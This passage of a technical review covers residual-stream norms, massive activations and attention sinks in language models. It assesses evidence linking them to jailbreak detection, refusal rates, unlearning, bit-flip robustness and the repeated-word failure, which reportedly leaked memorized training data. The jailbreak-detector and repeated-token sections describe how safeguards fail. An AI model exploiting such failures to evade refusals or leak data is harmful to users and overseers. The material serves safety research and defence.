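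Of 16 models, 15 scored below this reference value, which suggests that their updates are correlated. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored about 18% above it. The researchers had averaged each passage's hidden states over all its tokens, which gave tokens with large norms more weight. When they scaled every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, Gemma scored at least 27% below the reference, in line with the other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the first token's norm rises by a factor of 310 at layer 2, leaving out that token moved the score from 24% to 41% below the reference. In a passage of 100 tokens, a token with 310 times the norm of each of the others contributes about three quarters of the summed norms. A comparison of averaged hidden states may therefore depend mostly on one token that has little to do with the text.

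### Evidence on safety failures

There is little direct evidence on how the residual norm relates to safety, and the norm is still mainly a descriptive measure. For jailbreaks, the most relevant comparison is in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026). The paper averaged the norm at each layer and token position in instruction-tuned models, separately for harmless and jailbreak prompts, and plotted the averages on a logarithmic scale. The two plots looked broadly similar, especially for Llama and Mistral, with consistent differences in some places. The paper did not test whether the norm could predict the type of prompt. It also did not compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so the differences may reflect the prompts' length or style rather than the failure of a safeguard.

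Their detector separated the two kinds of prompt well, but it used patterns extracted from the full hidden states. In another experiment, they took a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had already been removed and skipped the layers that the detector flagged. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent replies as blocks, and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping a layer removes both the size and the direction of its update, so the experiment does not test the norm specifically.

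An exploratory forum post reports that safe prompts had larger norms than harmful ones in Pythia-1.4B until the final layers. The Euclidean distance between the two groups peaked at layer 15 of 24, although their cosine similarity stayed above 0.99 until layer 23. The post proposes that refusal depends on magnitude rather than direction. However, Pythia-1.4B is a base model with no refusal training, so the result cannot explain refusal. The experiment also averaged hidden states over tokens, which gives the first token more weight in short prompts. If that token had an unusually large norm, a difference in prompt length alone could give one group's averaged states a larger norm. The post is at most weak evidence that the norm is associated with a prompt's topic or wording.

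A norm-based jailbreak detector would also have to distinguish jailbreaks from difficult but harmless questions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found larger norms when Qwen3 models reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, and larger norms on hard maths and science tests than on easier ones. Across layers, the norm had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with internal features associated with reasoning. In the last quarter of the layers, scaling hidden states with unusually large norms down to a tenth of their size reduced reasoning accuracy much more than doing the same to an equal share of randomly chosen states. This result links high-norm states to reasoning performance, although part of the effect may come from the importance of the tokens involved. The researchers caution that the norm indicates how intensively a model is reasoning, not whether its answer is factually correct.

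Research on hallucination has mostly used properties of hidden states other than the norm. *D-Score* (2026) uses ratios between singular values, which describe how widely a set of hidden states spreads in different directions. Doubling every state would leave these ratios unchanged. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how much attention and feed-forward blocks each contribute to hidden-state updates. Both papers provide evidence that hidden states contain information about hallucination, but neither shows that the norm predicts it.

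The norm does have a causal effect on confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the final layer that write in directions the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Their output increases the norm of the hidden state, so the final normalization shrinks the components that determine the logits. If the norm doubled in this way, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top token's probability would fall from 67% to 51%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In versions of the model without LayerNorm, disabling the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss. These interventions are evidence that the norm affects confidence,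 but they don't establish whether it changes the rate of hallucination, because a model can be confident and wrong.

The intervention most closely tied to a safety outcome comes from unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to produce a long vector in a fixed random direction at one layer when it processes hazardous text. A second training objective keeps hidden states for harmless text close to their original values. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that RMU can work well when the target vector is longer than the hazardous text's original hidden states. The paper proposes setting the target length as a multiple of the original norm, and tests the method on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

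RMU changes a state's length and direction together, so its success does not show that a larger norm alone removes knowledge. Under RMSNorm, lengthening a state without changing its direction should leave the next block's input unchanged. A long vector in a random direction could still be effective, because later updates of ordinary size would do little to turn it back.

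## Massive activations

The first token's unusually large norm, which distorted some of the averages in the previous section, comes largely from a few enormous entries in its vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these entries massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They barely vary from one prompt to the next, and trained models can stop working without them. They can be mistaken for instability because they can appear within a single layer and reach 10,000 times the size of a typical entry.

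### Size, location and constancy

Sun and colleagues count an entry as a massive activation if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median across all tokens at that layer. When LLaMA2-7B processed a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 entries qualified. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. Mixtral 8x7B had an entry of 7,100, and LLaMA2-70B had entries above 15,000. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* uses the largest entry relative to the median instead of fixed thresholds.

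Massive activations occur in fixed entries of the vector. In LLaMA2-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533, and the activations occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token, while Mixtral also has them on words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations occur on tokens with little meaning because overwriting those tokens loses little information. They also distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are vector entries with fairly large values for many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them coincides with a massive activation.

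Across 100 text passages, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of its size. A more ordinary entry, at the top 1% by magnitude, averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.7. To test whether the model uses these near-constant massive activations, Sun and colleagues overwrote them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and cut its average accuracy on five tests from 71.9% to 37.5%. Setting them to their averages left both measures unchanged. Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero did no damage. The model therefore depends on the massive activations but not on their variation, and they work like a bias, a constant that a network adds whatever its input.

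This constancy limits what massive activations can reveal about a prompt. Many models put the same start token before every prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, so in these models its hidden states are identical for every prompt at every layer. A measure based only on these states cannot distinguish a jailbreak from a harmless request, but it could differ between two models, or between one model before and after fine-tuning.

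### How one layer produces them

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to a single layer in each of ten models, such as layer 2 in Mistral 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Their main example is Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker, so its first token can be any word. Before layer 7, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. At layer 7, RMSNorm scales every token's vector to the same length before the feed-forward block, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The first token has large values where the gains are largest, so its normalized vector is much longer than the rest. The feed-forward block amplifies it further, and the result enters the residual stream several hundred times larger than at the previous layer.

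The later layers add comparatively small updates, so the residual stream carries the vector forward almost unchanged. Its length and direction stayed nearly the same through the middle layers, on prompts of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens that included maths problems and open-ended text. When Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block from layer 7, large values still appeared in the middle layers but then faded. When they removed the normalization step instead, the massive activation persisted but was much smaller. They concluded that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the activation, while normalization controls its scale.

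The layer where massive activations appear may depend on how researchers run the model. Shi and colleagues list layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein found the first token's norm rising 310-fold at layer 2. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes massive activations to a few early feed-forward blocks rather than one.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined what happens inside the feed-forward block. The blocks in Llama models compute

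FeedForward(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

where h is the normalized state, the three W's are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) is close to z for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. Suppose that one entry of h, with value x, is much larger than the others, and that the weights connecting it to internal unit j are g_j in W_gate and u_j in W_up. The unit's value is then approximately

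g_j u_j x² if g_j x is positive, and 0 otherwise

Doubling x therefore quadruples the unit's value. The block multiplies that value by the unit's column in W_down and sums the results across all units.

In Llama 3.2 1B, entry 894 of the block's input controls whether massive activations appear. When Mao and colleagues gave the model five random tokens, this entry was 8.8 for the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. Only the first token then produced massive activations, of around 400. When entry 894 is large, the block's output is dominated by one of its 8,192 units, whose column in W_down has a few values far larger than the rest. To test whether entry 894 was the cause, the researchers fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value into a chosen position. This produced massive activations when the position was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. They found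 a similar controlling entry in all six models they examined. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes the block as a quadratic amplifier, but Mao and colleagues found that this explanation relies on an approximation that roughly holds in only one of the six models.

The next layer normalizes the vector again, which makes different first tokens look alike. For example, if one entry in a vector of 4,096 is 1,000 and the rest are about 1 in size, the root mean square is 15.7, so normalization turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.06. Attention therefore receives nearly the same input whatever the first token was, which helps create attention sinks.

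Massive activations are therefore a form of stability in the ordinary sense, because very different first tokens end up with almost the same vector. A monitor for sudden jumps between layers would still flag layer 7 of Qwen3-4B on every prompt, including harmless ones.

### Artefact or function

Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations or develop them as a side effect of their design. Zeroing them ruins a trained model, but a model trained differently might never come to rely on them. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 whose attention heads each had an extra learned key and value that stayed constant across inputs. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) attributes their co-occurrence with attention sinks largely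 to pre-norm design. Without pre-norm, one could occur without the other. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also describes massive activations in hybrid models, which use softmax attention in some layers and a less compute-intensive, linear form in others.

In June 2026, Vemula, in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested one version of the artefact theory. The residual stream serves both as a scratchpad for intermediate results and as the source of the final answer. If massive activations are a makeshift way to protect a stable signal from being overwritten, a model with a separate, protected channel should not need them. Vemula therefore split the stream into a scratch stream D, which layers can write to and erase, and a protected stream C, which they can only add to:

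C(l) = C(l−1) + c(l) · P(D(l))

Here c(l) is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts as the identity, so it initially copies D unchanged. By the end of training, the model computes its output from C alone.

The outlier appeared in the protected stream as well. Vemula measured its size by averaging each entry's absolute value over all tokens and dividing the largest average by the median. In models with 290 million parameters, this ratio was 28.3 for an ordinary transformer and 7.0 for the protected stream. The protected stream's outlier was 3.36 times as large on the first token as on the average token. When Vemula made the model use the protected stream more sparingly, this figure rose to 4.69, and the same entry was the largest in 96% of the layers instead of 58%. Models with 160 million parameters also had a first-token outlier in the protected stream. Models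 of the same size predicted text about equally well.

Vemula concludes that the outliers probably serve a function. They could also have been copied from the scratch stream, which feeds the protected one and had the same largest entry. A comparison model that normalized its queries and keys weakens the case that models need outliers. Its ratio was only 6.8, its outlier was smaller on the first token than elsewhere, and it performed no worse. The ordinary 290-million-parameter transformer was also an unusual baseline, because its largest entry was no bigger on the first token than on average. The experiment shows that a protected channel does not prevent outliers, but not whether a model must have them.

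Training also affects where massive activations appear and how large they become. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds and found that no two shared any of their three largest entries. In the version it followed most closely, the final three largest entries were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. In smaller models, the peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. A difference in the size of massive activations between two models may therefore reflect their training settings and have nothing to do with safety.

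### Distorted similarity scores

Massive activations matter for every other measure of instability because they can dominate the distance between two hidden states. Consider two vectors of 4,096 entries that share one entry of 1,000. Their other 4,095 entries are all 1 or −1, chosen at random and independently, so apart from the shared entry the vectors are unrelated. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. The shared entry contributes 1,000,000 to the dot product, while the others mostly cancel out. Each squared length is 1,000,000 + 4,095, so

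cosine similarity ≈ 1,000,000 / 1,004,095 ≈ 0.996

Without the shared entry, the similarity would be close to 0. With it, the similarity would be 0.992 even if every other entry in the second vector had the opposite sign to its counterpart in the first. A researcher who saw a score above 0.99 might conclude that the representation had hardly changed, although every entry except the shared one was different.

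Euclidean distance has the opposite weakness. If the large entry is the same in both vectors, the distance between them is about 90, all of it from the unrelated entries. If it is 1,000 in one vector and 900 in the other, that difference adds more to the distance than all the other entries together. Variation of this size is realistic, since the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across passages, about 700 times the median entry.

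Averaging over tokens dilutes the large entry but makes the result depend on prompt length. Suppose only the first token has the entry of 1,000 and all other entries are random as before. The averaged states of two unrelated prompts then have a similarity of about 0.96 if each prompt has 10 tokens, about 0.71 with 100 tokens, and about 0.20 with 1,000. Long jailbreak prompts would therefore seem much more varied than short harmless questions even if the text had no effect on the vectors.

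Real models also show high similarity between unrelated states. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which a few entries, some as large as 3,000, dominated several standard similarity measures. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. The paper attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to lie within a narrow cone, and does not link it to massive activations.

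The paper's remedy is to scale the vectors to length 1 and subtract a common midpoint before comparing them. Subtracting an average removes the constant part of a massive activation but leaves its variation, which in LLaMA2-13B is about 20 times that of the more ordinary entry. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation puts all entries on the same scale. Researchers can also leave out the first token and the few affected positions, and report the result with and without them. If a link between instability and jailbreaks disappears when they remove two of 4,096 entries, it probably does not reflect a general change in the representation.

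### Masking and refusals

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on safety. They argue that the first token's rigid direction makes attention less responsive to the prompt, and they propose a method, WeMask, to make that direction less rigid. At each layer where it is applied, WeMask finds the dimensions with the largest gains in the normalization step before attention and sets only the first token's values in those dimensions to zero.

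They applied WeMask to Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning it on human judgments of helpful and harmless replies. They masked entries only when running the finished model in one set of tests, and also during fine-tuning in another. SORRY-Bench measures compliance with unsafe requests, so lower scores are safer. XSTest tests for over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and higher scores are better.

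| Entries masked | SORRY-Bench, finished model only | SORRY-Bench, also in fine-tuning | XSTest, finished model only | XSTest, also in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.18 | 3.18 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 3.18 | 2.96 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| 30% | 3.48 | 2.22 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| 50% | 3.26 | 2.74 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| 70% | 2.74 | 1.71 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| 100% | 3.04 | 10.45 | 79.8 | 69.6 |

Partially masking the finished model changed the SORRY-Bench score by less than half a point in either direction, with no steady trend as the masked share grew. Partial masking during fine-tuning lowered the score at every setting, by up to 1.5 points, again with no steady trend. These changes are small and the starting score was already low, so they are at most weak evidence that loosening the first token's direction makes a model safer.

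The jump to 10.45 with full masking is much larger, but general damage to the model may have caused it. In separate models fine-tuned on maths, full masking cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 20.3% to 14.6%. Accuracy on harder competition problems fell from 5.9% to 1.5%, but hardly changed on a third maths test. Because these were not the models used in the safety tests, their scores don't measure how much general ability the less safe model had lost. A mismatch between training and testing could also have contributed. During fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues masked every layer after the massive activation appeared, but in the maths and safety tests they masked only one layer. The fully masked model had therefore learned to work without the first token's content, but was tested with that content restored in most layers.

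XSTest gains alone do not show that a model is safer, because a model that refused nothing would also avoid over-refusal. When Shi and colleagues fully masked one layer of the finished model, XSTest rose by 13.6 points while SORRY-Bench stayed near its starting value, which suggests fewer mistaken refusals without more harmful compliance. In the model fine-tuned with full masking, XSTest rose by 3.4 points but harmful compliance more than tripled, which is consistent with the model refusing less across all kinds of requests.

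Shi and colleagues also tested WeMask after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where lower scores are safer, masking the finished model lowered the score from 33.8 to 32.8. Masking during training as well gave a score of 33.6.

WeMask selects entries by their gains rather than their size, so it is not a clean test of massive activations. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest entries instead, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test, fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. Masking random entries reduced it to 56.0%. They did not run these two controls on the safety tests, so even the favourable safety results do not show that the choice of entries mattered. The experiments are interventional evidence about changing the first token's input to attention, but they do not establish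 that massive activations affect refusals.

### Bit errors

Large activations can also make a model more vulnerable to memory errors. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies bit flips in a model's stored weights, which can result from cosmic radiation or a deliberate attack on memory chips. A feed-forward or attention block multiplies each weight by an activation x, so an error of ΔW in a weight changes the block's output by x · ΔW. The same error changes that output 30 times as much when x is 6 as when it is 0.2.

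In each of 500 trials, Liu and Chen randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits in OPT-125M, a small Meta model. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%), reaching 6,442 in the worst. They traced representative collapses to single flipped bits, all in weights that multiply entry 706 of one layer's input. This entry reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. It is an outlier, but far too small to be a massive activation by Sun and colleagues' definition.

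As a defence, Liu and Chen rotate the activations so that each large entry spreads over many positions, and apply the matching rotation to the weights. Before rounding, the two rotations cancel out, so the layer's output is unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, random bit flips caused 34 collapses in 1,000 trials without the rotation and none with it. Three other models collapsed only once or twice in 1,000 trials without the rotation, so a count of zero with it is weak evidence of protection. When an attacker chose which bits to flip, all eight unprotected models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 18 flips, while six of the rotated models were still below that perplexity after 100 flips.

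These experiments provide interventional evidence that concentrating large values in a few positions makes a model more vulnerable to bit errors. This evidence concerns reliability rather than safety, because Liu and Chen did not measure whether the damaged models still refused harmful requests.

### Adversarial perturbations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) connects massive activations with robustness rather than fragility. The researchers studied small image classifiers, a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and the Pythia language models. They used AutoAttack, a set of methods that search for small input changes that cause wrong predictions. The attack changed pixels for the image classifiers and token embeddings for the language models, and the researchers checked whether the language models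 still predicted the correct next token.

Their explanation starts from the points at which a network's neurons switch on or off. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, the distance from an input vector x to this boundary is

|w · x + b| / ||w||

A very large entry in x usually makes the distance larger, so a small perturbation is less likely to switch the neuron. As training progressed, massive activations grew, fewer boundaries lay close to the data and the models resisted more attacks. The proof covers a simple network with residual connections but without attention or normalization, so it does not directly apply to a transformer.

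To test causation, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack. In the small GPT, zeroing four activations cut this share from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 57.3%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing six cut it from 6.6% to 1.0%, compared with 6.1% for six random ones. However, accuracy without an attack also fell, from 63.5% to 26.0% in the small GPT and by about half in Pythia-160M. The loss of robustness may not be a separate effect, because a badly damaged model may make less confident predictions, which any attack could change more easily.

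The language models in these experiments also had large activations on every token, a pattern closer to Sun and colleagues' outlier features than to the few isolated entries in LLaMA2. The attacks also differ from jailbreaks. They shifted embeddings by tiny amounts, which an attacker who types a prompt cannot do, because a prompt can only be changed by whole tokens. They also only had to make the next predicted token wrong, whereas a jailbreak has to change a refusal into a useful harmful answer.

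## Attention sinks and the repeated-token failure

Attention sinks are a normal feature of language models, and the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In one well-studied failure, the mechanism that creates sinks malfunctions when a prompt repeats a word many times, and the model starts producing unrelated text.

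### Why attention needs somewhere to go

Because softmax weights add up to 1, a head has to distribute its full attention even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head can attend to 100 tokens, none useful. If they all have the same score, each gets a weight of 1%, and the head adds the average of 100 unrelated value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token's score is 7 higher than the others, it gets about 92% of the attention and the rest share 8%. If the first token's value vector also has a very small norm, the head adds almost nothing.

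In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe an attention head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so attending to the marker effectively turns the head off.

The first token's value vector can be short even though its hidden state is very large, because normalization removes the hidden state's size before the model computes keys and values. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key is also unusually short in Llama 3 8B. An attention score depends on ‖q‖‖k‖cos θ, where q is the query, k is the key and θ is the angle between them. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction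 as other tokens' queries, and the large cosine more than makes up for the short key.

### Measuring sinks in ordinary models

Gu and colleagues define the sink score of token k in one attention head as

s(k) = (1 / (T − k + 1)) Σ A(i, k)

where A(i, k) is the weight that token i gives to token k, T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs from i = k to T. Tokens before k are left out because they cannot attend to it, but the token's attention to itself counts. If four tokens give the first one weights of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, its score is 0.85. The sink rate is the share of heads in which the first token's score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. It tends to fall as texts get longer, so Gu and colleagues compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

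Other definitions can give different results. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides by T for every token, which leaves the first token's score unchanged but lowers the scores of later tokens. Su and colleagues describe a criterion that requires the total attention a token receives to exceed the average total by a large factor, such as 1,000. Since the weights each token gives out add up to 1, the average total in one head is 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could contain a sink.

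Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 99.0% in Llama 3 8B before chat training and 98.9% after it. In Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 97.5% to 88.3%. They also found sinks in models as small as Pythia-14M and on random-token inputs. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. Comparing sink rates between models is therefore of little use for judging safety unless the models have similar size and training.

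### Competing accounts

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, models without it should not have them. Gu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Its sink rate was 2.5%, compared with 45.1% for a softmax model of the same size, and its loss was only slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07). In smaller models, sinks returned when the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to add up to 1.

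*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) presents a proof that softmax models need strong sinks to do well on a task that depends on a trigger token. In a test of single-layer models, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first position except at the trigger. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, solved the task about as well without a sink.

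A learned key that corresponds to no token can also act as a sink. When Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero, that key became the sink in 73% of heads, the first token's sink rate fell to zero, and the loss barely changed.

Barbero and colleagues offer an account of what sinks are for. Attention averages information across tokens, and after many layers of averaging, the hidden states of different tokens can become nearly identical. A sink slows this over-mixing because it leaves less attention for other tokens. It should also limit how far a change in one token spreads. They bound the effect of token i's initial vector on token j's final one:

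‖∂v_j(L) / ∂v_i(0)‖ ≤ C^L Σ ᾱ(L) ᾱ(L−1) … ᾱ(1)

Here L is the number of layers and C is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch a change. The sum runs over every path from i to j. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for one step of the path, summed over the heads, with an extra term if the step stays at the same token. In a model with one head per layer, a sink that takes 90% of the attention leaves at most 10% for other tokens, so a path that moves between ordinary tokens twice contributes at most 1%. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

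To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". This altered later hidden states much more when they also removed the start marker. But removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the sink's effect. They also trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts, as the over-mixing account predicts.

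*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports results that are hard to reconcile with this prediction. In models with 7 billion parameters, increasing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink rate only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When the training loss covered only positions from 1,024 onward, the rate fell to 13.0%. The paper concludes that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to predict the next token. The two sets of experiments used models of very different sizes, so the disagreement may be partly due to scale.

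In a third account, sinks result from massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's norm then stayed at no more than twice that of other tokens, and the sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm had an average correlation of 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. In some models, sinks persisted after a similar intervention.

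The ablation shows that Llama 3 8B depends on massive activations to create its sinks, but a model trained differently may not need them. The table gives results from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* for 7-billion-parameter models that each differ from an ordinary one in one respect.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
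| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention output gated by the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third models kept their sinks without comparably large activations, while the last had far larger activations and fewer sinks. The gated model multiplies the attention output by factors computed from the current hidden state, so it can reduce a head's output directly. Gates that did not depend on the input left the sink rate above 40%, which supports the view that a sink substitutes for a gate.

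The accounts are partly compatible. The softmax rule explains why a head needs an outlet for attention, and massive activations explain how many current models make the first token a suitable one. Sinks may reduce mixing, make short-range prediction easier, or both. Each head in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models already has an outlet, a learned score that absorbs attention without belonging to any token, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks on the first token. They suggest that this outlet is insufficient because it has no value vector and so cannot add a constant to the residual stream. Another possible reason is that its score is the same for every query. The extra key that worked for Gu and colleagues also had a value of zero, but its score depended on the query.

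### Removing sinks from a trained model

Models can learn to work without sinks, but a trained model usually depends on the ones it has. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start marker at the beginning of every text. Removing the marker afterwards reduced the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed sinks on whatever token came first and had a loss of 2.70. Gu and colleagues found that removing a learned outlet after training eliminated the sink but greatly reduced performance. Shi and colleagues recommend moderating sinks rather than eliminating them, and their masking method weakens sinks only partly.

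A safety failure that follows the removal of sinks may therefore reflect general damage.

### How a repeated word becomes a sink

When asked to repeat a word over and over, some models start correctly and then drift into unrelated text. Researchers first reported this in 2023 in ChatGPT, which also revealed memorized training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the drift to the mechanism that creates attention sinks. They studied Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, focusing on Llama 2.

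Llama 2 has no direct signal that marks a token as the first. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so the token attends mainly to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state lies in a different region from those of later tokens. A single unit in the next feed-forward block separates the two groups perfectly. One layer later, a few units that Yona and colleagues call sink neurons respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's hidden state. These values are the massive activations that attract attention in later layers.

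This circuit detects a token that has attended only to copies of itself. Normally only the first token fits that description, but the later copies in a long run of one word come close. Llama's position signals affect only queries and keys, so identical tokens have identical value vectors in the first layer, and averaging any number of them gives the same vector.

The start marker and the instruction come before the run and pull the average away from that vector, but their influence shrinks as the run gets longer. Suppose that n copies of a word follow k other tokens. Yona and colleagues prove that, after the first attention step, the hidden state of the last copy differs from that of the word on its own by at most

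2 r k e^δ / n

where r is the length of the longest value vector and e^δ limits how far any token's attention can exceed an equal share. Doubling the run halves this limit. They extend the proof to all the layers, so with enough copies the last hidden state becomes indistinguishable from that of the word alone. In Llama 2, the first attention layer's output showed this convergence within 500 copies.

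As a run of repeated tokens grew longer, the norms of the copies rose at the layer where sinks form until they were close to the first token's. In the middle layers, repeated copies of "the" attracted about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. Yona and colleagues conclude that this misdirected attention derails the output. Llama 3 needed about nine times as many copies as Llama 1 before attention was misdirected in this way.

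Gu and colleagues had found independent evidence for part of this chain a few months earlier. When they filled the whole input with copies of one token, the first token's sink rate fell to zero in Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, but remained at 62% in GPT-2 XL. They proved that in models with position signals like Llama's, all the copies have the same hidden state, including the massive activations. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so its copies differ from the start.

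The sink mechanism was still active despite the zero. Every token had become a sink, so none stood out. If each of 64 tokens spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token's score would be about 0.07, well below the threshold of 0.3. A monitor that tracked only the first token's sink score would therefore wrongly report a loss of sinks.

### The ablation and the repair

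To identify the sink neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons in a feed-forward block by how much they added to the start marker's hidden state, then zeroed the top-ranked ones. In each of the four models, this identified one or two neurons. Zeroing them greatly reduced the norms of both the start marker and the repeated words, which is interventional evidence that the same neurons enlarge both. Zeroing the neurons is not a good repair, because it also removes the large norm behind the model's normal sink.

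The proposed patch does not change a sink neuron's activity on the first token. It records the neuron's activity on the second token, which is usually low, and sets the neuron to that value on every later token, including those the model generates. Yona and colleagues report that the patch prevents the derailment, and illustrate this with two prompts to Llama 1. They also measured the patch's effect on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the table shows the change in each score, in points.

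| Test | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for Llama 2. But Mistral lost about half a point to one point on every test, with the largest drop on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. None of the tests measured refusals. In Llama 2, the patch might also suppress the massive activation that normally occurs on the first full stop or line break. If it does, the scores suggest that losing this activation has little effect on the model's performance on these tests.

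The patch changes one internal quantity and reportedly stops the failure while mostly preserving general ability, so the evidence on derailment is interventional. That evidence is still limited, because Yona and colleagues do not report how often the model derailed on a set of prompts with and without the patch, or compare the patch with an equally large change to an unrelated neuron.

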